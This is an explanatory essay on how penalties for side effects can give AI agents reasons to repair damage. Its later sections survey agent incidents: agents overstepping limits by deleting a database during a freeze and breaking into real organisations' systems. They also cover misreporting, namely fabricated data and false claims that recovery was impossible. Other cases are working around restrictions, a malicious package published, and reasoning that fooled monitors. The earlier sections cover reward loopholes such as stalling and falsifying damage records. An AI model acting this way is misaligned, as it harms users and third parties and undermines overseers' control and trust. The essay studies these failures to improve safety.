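A chain also doesn't specify how much worse each link is than the one before. Governatori and Rotolo describe the links as acceptable alternatives, with a preference for the first. A robot with limited time would need a measure of how strong that preference is, and a reinforcement learner needs that measure to be a number.

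### Training agents on a second duty

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which a designer writes rules in a temporal logic, which has symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until", and a reinforcement learning agent earns extra reward for satisfying them. A restraining bolt is a device in *Star Wars* that makes droids obey.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* that rewarding an agent for complying with a rule can make it stall. An agent complies with "if you are at a tree, don't take wood" whenever it is not at a tree, so it earns the extra reward at almost every step and collects more by making the game last longer.

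In one small example, a merchant gets 50 points for collecting wood or ore and 100 for each item delivered to market. The extra reward must be above about 103 per step to make the merchant leave the wood alone. But above about 60, the merchant does better by staying in a bandits' den and repeatedly failing to escape, so no single value prevents both taking the wood and staying in the den.

The 2024 design therefore punishes violations of each rule separately instead of rewarding compliance. If the designer joined "never enter a dangerous area" and "if you enter one, hand over your goods when attacked" into a single formula, the first half would make the second redundant, as in Chisholm's puzzle. With separate punishments, a merchant that has broken the first rule still has a reason to follow the second.

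In the test, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods during an attack. The map forced it through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second one, although the route through it offered more to collect. It did so only because the designers reset the rule after each violation. Without the reset, the punishment would have been the same whether or not the merchant entered the second area.

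Neufeld's group had picked punishments of 5 and 120 by trial and error. A year later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treated each rule as a separate objective in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* and computed the smallest punishments that would work, 2.9 and 67.7. The larger figure reflects how much the merchant stands to lose by handing over the goods. It doesn't mean that refusing is 23 times as bad as entering the area.

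The method guarantees that the best policy minimises violations in the designer's order of priority, but it requires a lot of computation. For another pair of rules on the same small map, it took about two and a half hours and needed a machine with up to 256 GB of memory.

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) moved to neural networks and the game Pac-Man, and searched for good punishments by sampling. In one version, Pac-Man had to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, was not supposed to eat ghosts at all, and had to stand still for a turn after eating one. It could not obey both of the first two rules, so it needed the third for when it broke the second.

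Twenty agents were trained with each of two learning methods, and every agent played 10,000 games. Agents trained on the rules with one method never failed to stand still, and those trained with the other failed about 0.003 times a game. Agents trained without the rules failed about 3.4 times a game. Those trained with the rules ate about one ghost a game, as the first rule required, compared with more than three and a half for those trained without them.

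Neufeld and colleagues also argue against ranking rules too strictly. If avoiding collisions always came first, a self-driving car would never leave the garage, because any journey carries some risk. They therefore let a large improvement on a minor rule outweigh a slight decline on a major one.

These experiments show that an agent can learn a duty that begins only after a violation, but they don't test repair. Handing over goods ends an attack, and standing still for a turn is closer to a penance, but neither restores anything the agent damaged. The designer also has to list each rule and the duty that follows from breaking it, while side-effect penalties avoid the need for such a list.

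### Charging for damage and crediting repair

A side-effect penalty could supply the numbers without such a list if it rose when the agent caused damage and fell when the agent repaired it. The account below is an illustration, not a published proposal. Its central formula comes from the literature, but the rest extends the earlier calculations for the door and the belt. Nobody appears to have tested the combination.

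In the door story, the stepwise agent earned 1 for the errand and lost 0.5 for opening the door. Suppose it now gets 0.5 back for closing the door. It then has a reason to do so, because it finishes with the full 1 if it closes the door and only 0.5 if it leaves it open.

The credit must not be larger than the charge. If opening the door cost the agent 0.5 and closing it earned 0.6, the agent would gain 0.1 each time it did both. Ten rounds would earn it as much reward as the errand, and with no time limit it would keep opening and closing the door and never do the errand.

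A designer is unlikely to set 0.6 deliberately, but a poor forecast can create the same loophole. Suppose the agent opens the door when the forecast damage is only 0.1. The wind then rises, and closing the door prevents damage of 0.5. If the agent is penalised 0.1 for the danger it foresaw and rewarded 0.5 for the danger it averted, it gains 0.4 from a danger it created. It would therefore score higher by opening doors shortly before storms that its forecasts underestimate.

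To close this loophole, the agent must also pay when the danger grows. The account then works like a running balance, d, which measures how far the world now differs from the initial inaction baseline, with the weight β already included. At each step the agent pays

γ·d(next) − d(now)

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step the agent has to wait. A negative result is a credit. Naiff and Goel review this penalty, which comes from Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, in *All’s Well That Ends Well* (2022). With γ at 0.9, opening the door, waiting one step and closing it gives these figures:

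| Action | d before | d after | Penalty | Penalty discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.045 |
| Close the door | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.405 |
| Total | | | | 0 |

The total is zero because each balance appears twice, once as the "next" of one step and once as the "now" of the following step, and the two cancel. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Over T steps, only the ends remain:

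total penalty = γᵀ·d(last state) − d(first state)

The agent starts in the same state as the baseline, so the first balance is zero and, as Griffin and colleagues prove, the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. The agent can't gain by repeatedly causing damage and repairing it, because each repair returns the balance to where it was. They report that the penalty prevented side effects in a range of grid worlds while still letting agents complete their tasks.

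The same formula can put numbers on a chain of duties. Let d be 0 for an unbroken vase, 0.2 for a glued one and 0.5 for one in pieces. Ignoring discounting, a robot that breaks the vase receives a penalty of 0.5 and gets 0.3 back for gluing it. It has a reason to mend the vase but would still have done better not to break it. The designer only has to ensure that the value for the glued vase lies between the other two.

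However, a penalty that depends only on the final state does not count harm that ends before that state is reached. An agent could block a fire exit with boxes all day, clear it at closing time and incur no net penalty, although people were in danger for hours. A designer would need to add a separate penalty for each step that such a danger lasts, and later repairs should never cancel it.

Discounting creates a second difficulty. A final balance charged at step T is multiplied by γᵀ, so it matters less the later the episode ends. With γ at 0.99, an agent that has finished its task and left the door open can reduce a penalty of 0.5 to about 0.18 by making the episode last another 100 steps. If the episode never ends, the penalty disappears. The agent therefore has a reason to stall unless the designer fixes the length of the episode.

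### The belt again

The account gives the wrong result in the conveyor belt case because it uses the initial inaction baseline. Lifting the vase to safety raises the balance to 0.5, and putting it back on the belt lowers the balance to zero and earns the agent 0.5.

So the agent should earn credit only for undoing effects that are not task effects. Lindner and colleagues make much the same distinction between means and consequences. The simplest way to apply this rule is to exclude the rescued vase from the side-effect penalty. The agent then gains nothing by putting the vase back, but it is also not penalised if it later smashes it.

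A better version starts a new entry for the vase once it is off the belt, and compares the vase's condition with "safe" from then on. Lifting the vase carries no penalty, putting it back carries a penalty of 0.5, and lifting it off again cancels that 0.5. The table compares this version with the stepwise penalty and with the account that covers every effect. It leaves out discounting and uses the earlier figures for the red light.

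| Story | What the agent does | Stepwise, every change counts | Account for every effect | Account with task effects separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Leaves it open | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Door | Closes it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red light | Runs the pedestrian over | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Red light | Stops, then arrives | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Belt | Leaves the vase safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Belt | Puts the vase back | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

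Only the last column favours the right action in all three stories. It does so because someone has already told the agent which effects belong to the task. A state-based reward would need the same information, and the designer would also have to work out a reward large enough to protect those effects.

### What the agent would have to record

In a grid world, the designer can run the simulation again without the agent and see what the agent changed. Nobody can do that with a real house, so the agent would need a record of each change, showing who caused it, whether the task called for it and who now relies on it. Even the Pac-Man experiments relied on the agent having correct labels for what was happening in the game. Neufeld and colleagues warn that wrong labels would lead to undeserved punishments and missed ones.

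The first entry, who caused the change, keeps the agent from taking responsibility for everything. Suppose a burglar left the front door open and the record wrongly lists the agent as the cause. If the agent loses 0.5 when the entry appears and regains 0.5 for closing the door, the mistake does little harm, though the agent now has a reason to stop other people from opening doors. If it receives the 0.5 without the earlier penalty, it gains whenever it closes a door that a burglar left open. A sensible safeguard is to cap the reward for repairing a change at the penalty the agent has already received for that change. If the agent left the door open and the record wrongly lists the burglar as the cause, the agent has no reason to close it.

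In the discussion under *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a post about agents that stop other people from changing things, a reader considers a penalty that exempts a list of permitted changes. The penalty would need accurate, task-specific causal information, which the reader calls "a big ask", and the post's author agrees. The reader adds that an agent could escape the penalty by acting through permitted changes whose knock-on effects are hard to predict.

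An agent could also have someone else open the door. Naiff and Goel describe a similar loophole in penalties that measure the agent's own abilities, which it can avoid by building a second agent or persuading a person to act for it. They also warn that an agent may gain by altering its model of the world so that its impact looks small. An agent that keeps the record of its damage would have the same incentive to falsify it, so the record should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

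The agent gains 0.5 each time the second entry records that the task called for a change, because task effects are not penalised. If the agent classifies its own effects, it therefore gains by interpreting its instructions broadly. An agent sent to the shop could decide that airing the house was part of the errand. The user or designer should therefore classify the effects before the agent starts, but they may leave something out. In the belt example, if nobody lists the vase's safety as a task effect, the agent again gains 0.5 for putting the vase back.

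The third entry, which records who now relies on the change, has to be open to revision. If the user grows fond of the pond in the clay pit, the pit should stop counting as damage. But if the balance then drops from 0.5 to 0, the agent gains 0.5 for doing nothing, which gives it a reason to make people fond of whatever it leaves behind. The designer can prevent this by keeping the original charge and giving no credit either for the user's change of mind or for filling in the pit afterwards.

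Reliance is also the hardest of the three to observe. The agent may see the user sitting by the pond but not know that a neighbour has stopped filling a water trough because the animals now drink there. The agent should ask before undoing an old change, because if the record wrongly shows that nobody relies on it, the agent may destroy something that people can't easily replace. The opposite error leaves a pit that a person can fill in later.

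## What do AI agents do after they have caused damage?

Agents built on large language models now work on real files, databases and websites, where nobody has labelled every possible change in advance. Since 2025 several have caused damage, and companies and journalists have published accounts of what happened next. These accounts are a biased sample, because incidents in which an agent quickly repairs the damage are rarely reported.

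### A deleted database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the software. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. SFist (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway and then, by Lemkin's account, fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, would not work. According to one of Lemkin's posts, quoted in the AI Incident Database, the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback and got the data back. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, stated that a rollback covers database changes.

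Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin came to suspect the agent had either made up its answer or not known its recovery options. Either way, a user who believed the agent would have given up on data that was still recoverable. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent admitted when pushed that it had "panicked" and run commands without permission. The admission is useful as a record of what the agent did but much weaker as an explanation of why, since a language model can produce a plausible motive whether or not it is the true one.

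Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development and live databases, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these changes depends on the agent admitting what it did. The engineer Vanlightly, writing about what people have to do after AI errors, discusses the case alongside one in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out.

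### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In these tests a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden data. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models broke into real organisations' systems, and how each responded to signs that its targets were real.

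Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but carried on. In a longer assessment published that September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package, and the model assumed the first of them were scripted parts of the exercise. It used credentials from one system to get into a security company's database. PyPI's own security software removed the package.

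The third model, which Anthropic was using for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. Late in the run it worked out that the company was real, and stopped. This was the best response of the three, but it may have been luck, because the model usually went on attacking when Anthropic restarted it from points within the same run.

Anthropic's July account doesn't mention any of the models, including the one that stopped, undoing damage or warning anyone. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The earliest incident in that account dated from April, and in August the company found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. Opus 4.7 had written in its reasoning that the target was real, but this was not the same as reporting it, and nobody acted on it until the July review.

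At first Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they sincerely believed they were in a simulation. By September it considered that explanation too generous and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now describes the models' reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let the task continue. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the history, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

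That makes self-reports less useful, even from an agent that isn't hiding anything. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions. But when questioned later, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

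In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Here too, the testers discovered the problem and published it.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near a particular street (Hutchinson, 2026, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). Anthropic discovered the message 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The site had marked the message as spam, so no detective had read it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

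The model had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Hutchinson reports that its instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and sending anything destructive. They did not prohibit filling in forms. Designers who list forbidden actions will usually leave something out, and side-effect penalties were meant to solve this problem.

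Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model detected its mistake. It had probably classed the task as complete. It could easily have sent a second message withdrawing the first, but an agent has no reason to repair something it classes as a success.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this and similar cases into four kinds, including exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around a fee or access token to reach data. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This habit could be just as harmful during a repair. For example, an agent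 trying to restore a file might get around an access control to reach the backup.

### How often it happens

Developers publish some figures on destructive behaviour in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a destructive rate of 18–25% for that model in tests set in Anthropic's coding tool, compared with 40–48% for the older Opus 4.6. The testers put the model under pressure by writing the opening of its response, so rates in ordinary use should be far lower.

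The September assessment reports how newer models behaved in Anthropic's imitation of the PyPI test, where the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the more recent Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Those two models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which in this case was true.

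None of those percentages measures what a model does after it has caused damage. The nearest figure in the card summary comes from Anthropic's automated monitoring, which found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of Mythos Preview's completions, or two in a million. But nearly all completions involve no damage and so give the model nothing to hide. Suppose a model breaks something in one completion out of 100,000 and conceals it a fifth of the time. It would be dishonest in only two completions per million, even though it had deceived one in five of the users who suffered damage. A useful rate would be calculated only from cases where something had gone wrong.

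### Testing recovery

Two benchmarks from 2026 begin after something has gone wrong. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines harm recovery as returning a computer system from a harmful state to a safe one. Its benchmark, BackBench, has 50 scenarios on Ubuntu computers and covers five kinds of harm. For example, agents have to recover files, deal with exposed personal data or shut down malicious programs. The paper argues that prevention can't be enough, because a series of steps that each look safe can still end in harm. The scenarios test whether an agent can repair harm it is presented with, which is easier than noticing that it has caused harm.

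*UndoBench* (2026) separates an agent's competence at a task from its ability to recover when a fault interrupts the task. A single overall score can hide poor recovery. If faults interrupt 5% of tasks, an agent that completes every other task but makes every interrupted one worse still scores 95%.

In the paper's example, an agent instructs a bank to pay £100 and the connection drops before the bank replies. The agent should send the instruction again only if the payment failed, because otherwise another £100 leaves the account. The error message is the same in both cases, so the agent has to check the account to find out which has happened. A standard retry loop repeats the instruction immediately without checking, and charges the customer twice if the first payment went through.

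### What a rollback can undo

Engineers have been building tools that make an agent's actions reversible. *GoEX* (2024), an early example, lets users check an action's effects and undo them, rather than approve each action beforehand. It also limits how much damage an action can do. Chen and colleagues' STRATUS (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that manage cloud computing systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) says that a property of STRATUS called transactional no-regression serves as a rollback mechanism. According to the same survey, the evidence for such practices comes mostly from code repositories and test systems, and only one study covers agent applications in live use.

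A rollback has the same weakness as the starting-state baseline, because it removes every change made since the saved version, whoever made it. Suppose a shop saves its database at noon, customers place 40 orders, and an agent deletes the order table at 12:30. Restoring the noon version brings back the earlier orders but not the 40 new ones, which somebody then has to recover from elsewhere, such as the confirmation emails.

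A rollback may also remove evidence of what went wrong. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, it resets the conversation with the AI, so the agent could lose its own account of the mistake just when the user needs it. Two newer systems keep some of that information. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and surroundings together but preserves a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool to request a return to an earlier state while keeping a lesson about its mistake. Both systems keep this information to improve the agent's next attempt, but it could also be given to the user.

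In the second system, the agent's instructions are to request a rollback when its approach is no longer worth continuing, for instance because its actions repeat without progress or rest on a false assumption. These are signs that the task is going badly, so an agent that was making good progress while destroying someone's files would have no reason to request a rollback.

Some effects are beyond the reach of any rollback, because they lie in systems the agent doesn't control or in what people now know.

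| Damage | What a rollback can restore | What is still left to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a database that has a saved version | The records as they stood when somebody saved them | Re-enter later changes and tell the user about any gaps |
| The agent pays a bill twice | The agent's own record of the payment | Ask the recipient for a refund |
| The agent sends the police a false tip | Nothing, because the police already have it | Withdraw the tip and explain where it came from |
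| The agent publishes a malicious package | The registry as it was before | Warn everyone who installed it and replace stolen credentials |

An agent cannot take back a message it has sent, but promptly correcting it can still prevent most of the harm. If the false tip had reached detectives, they could have spent up to 81 days on it before Anthropic told them it was false.

### Repairing first or reporting first

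In its July report, Anthropic says explicitly that it most wants a model to recognise that a target is real and stop without being prompted. This standard leaves open what the agent should do about harm it has already caused. In these cases, people handled the response. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July, notified the three organisations on 27 July, and began repairing the damage with the two it could reach.

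*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* argues that leaving all corrective action to human operators is neither scalable nor practical. This is surely right for small mistakes, since operators don't want a message each time an agent deletes and recreates a file it misnamed. The argument is weaker for large mistakes, because agents can be badly wrong about the damage. Replit's agent did not know, or did not say, that the database was recoverable. If it had tried to rebuild the database from scratch, it might have overwritten the versions that Lemkin later used.

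Whether an agent should attempt a repair or wait for its owner depends partly on what waiting would cost. Suppose a shop loses £200 in sales while an agent waits an hour for its owner to reply. The agent could attempt a restoration at once, with a 5% chance of overwriting the only good backup, which would cost £20,000 to replace. The expected loss from acting is £1,000, which is more than the £200 lost by waiting, so the agent should wait. If it can first copy the backup somewhere safe, most of the risk disappears and it may reasonably go ahead. But the 5% is the agent's own estimate, and an agent that has just made a serious mistake in the same system should not trust that estimate much.

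Once the agent realised what it had done with the PyPI package, it should have withdrawn it without waiting for permission. The package was installed 15 times in about an hour, or once every four minutes on average, so a 20-minute wait would let about five more systems install it. Withdrawing the package is quick and doesn't make later repairs harder, provided the agent keeps a copy for investigators. The agent should report the incident immediately afterwards, because it can't find and warn everyone affected.

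An agent can often contain the damage immediately and wait for somebody's agreement before restoring anything. For instance, it can stop a program that is still deleting files without deciding how to recover the deleted ones. This approach also suits cases where the agent has no authority to make the repair. Restoring the database during Lemkin's freeze would have been another forbidden change, even if it was welcome. To restore the records it had deleted, Opus 4.7 would have had to keep using access that the company never gave it, and it might have disturbed traces that the company needed to work out what had happened. It should have stopped and told the people running the test.

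An agent that reports damage should also separate what it has checked from what it assumes. If the agent had told Lemkin, "The table is gone and I have not tried a rollback," he would have known to try one. A claim that recovery was impossible could easily have discouraged him from trying.

### Would a side-effect penalty have helped?

None of these accounts describes an agent trained with a side-effect penalty. The remedies in Anthropic's September assessment are to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, add more alignment training, improve monitoring and tighten security around tests. The rollback tools restore a saved state when someone requests it, and they work without changing the agent's reward.

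In the Replit case, the effect of a penalty would have depended on its baseline and its deviation measure. The initial inaction baseline would have given the agent a reason to restore the database, but the stepwise baseline would not have, as with the open door. If the deviation measure counted only the users in the database, an agent could reduce its penalty by filling the empty tables with invented users.

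Even the initial inaction baseline might discourage the right response to the false tip, which is to correct it, just as the baseline can penalise a robot for telling the owner about a broken vase. Once the spam filter had caught the tip, a correction would have changed far more than silence, because people would have had to investigate it.
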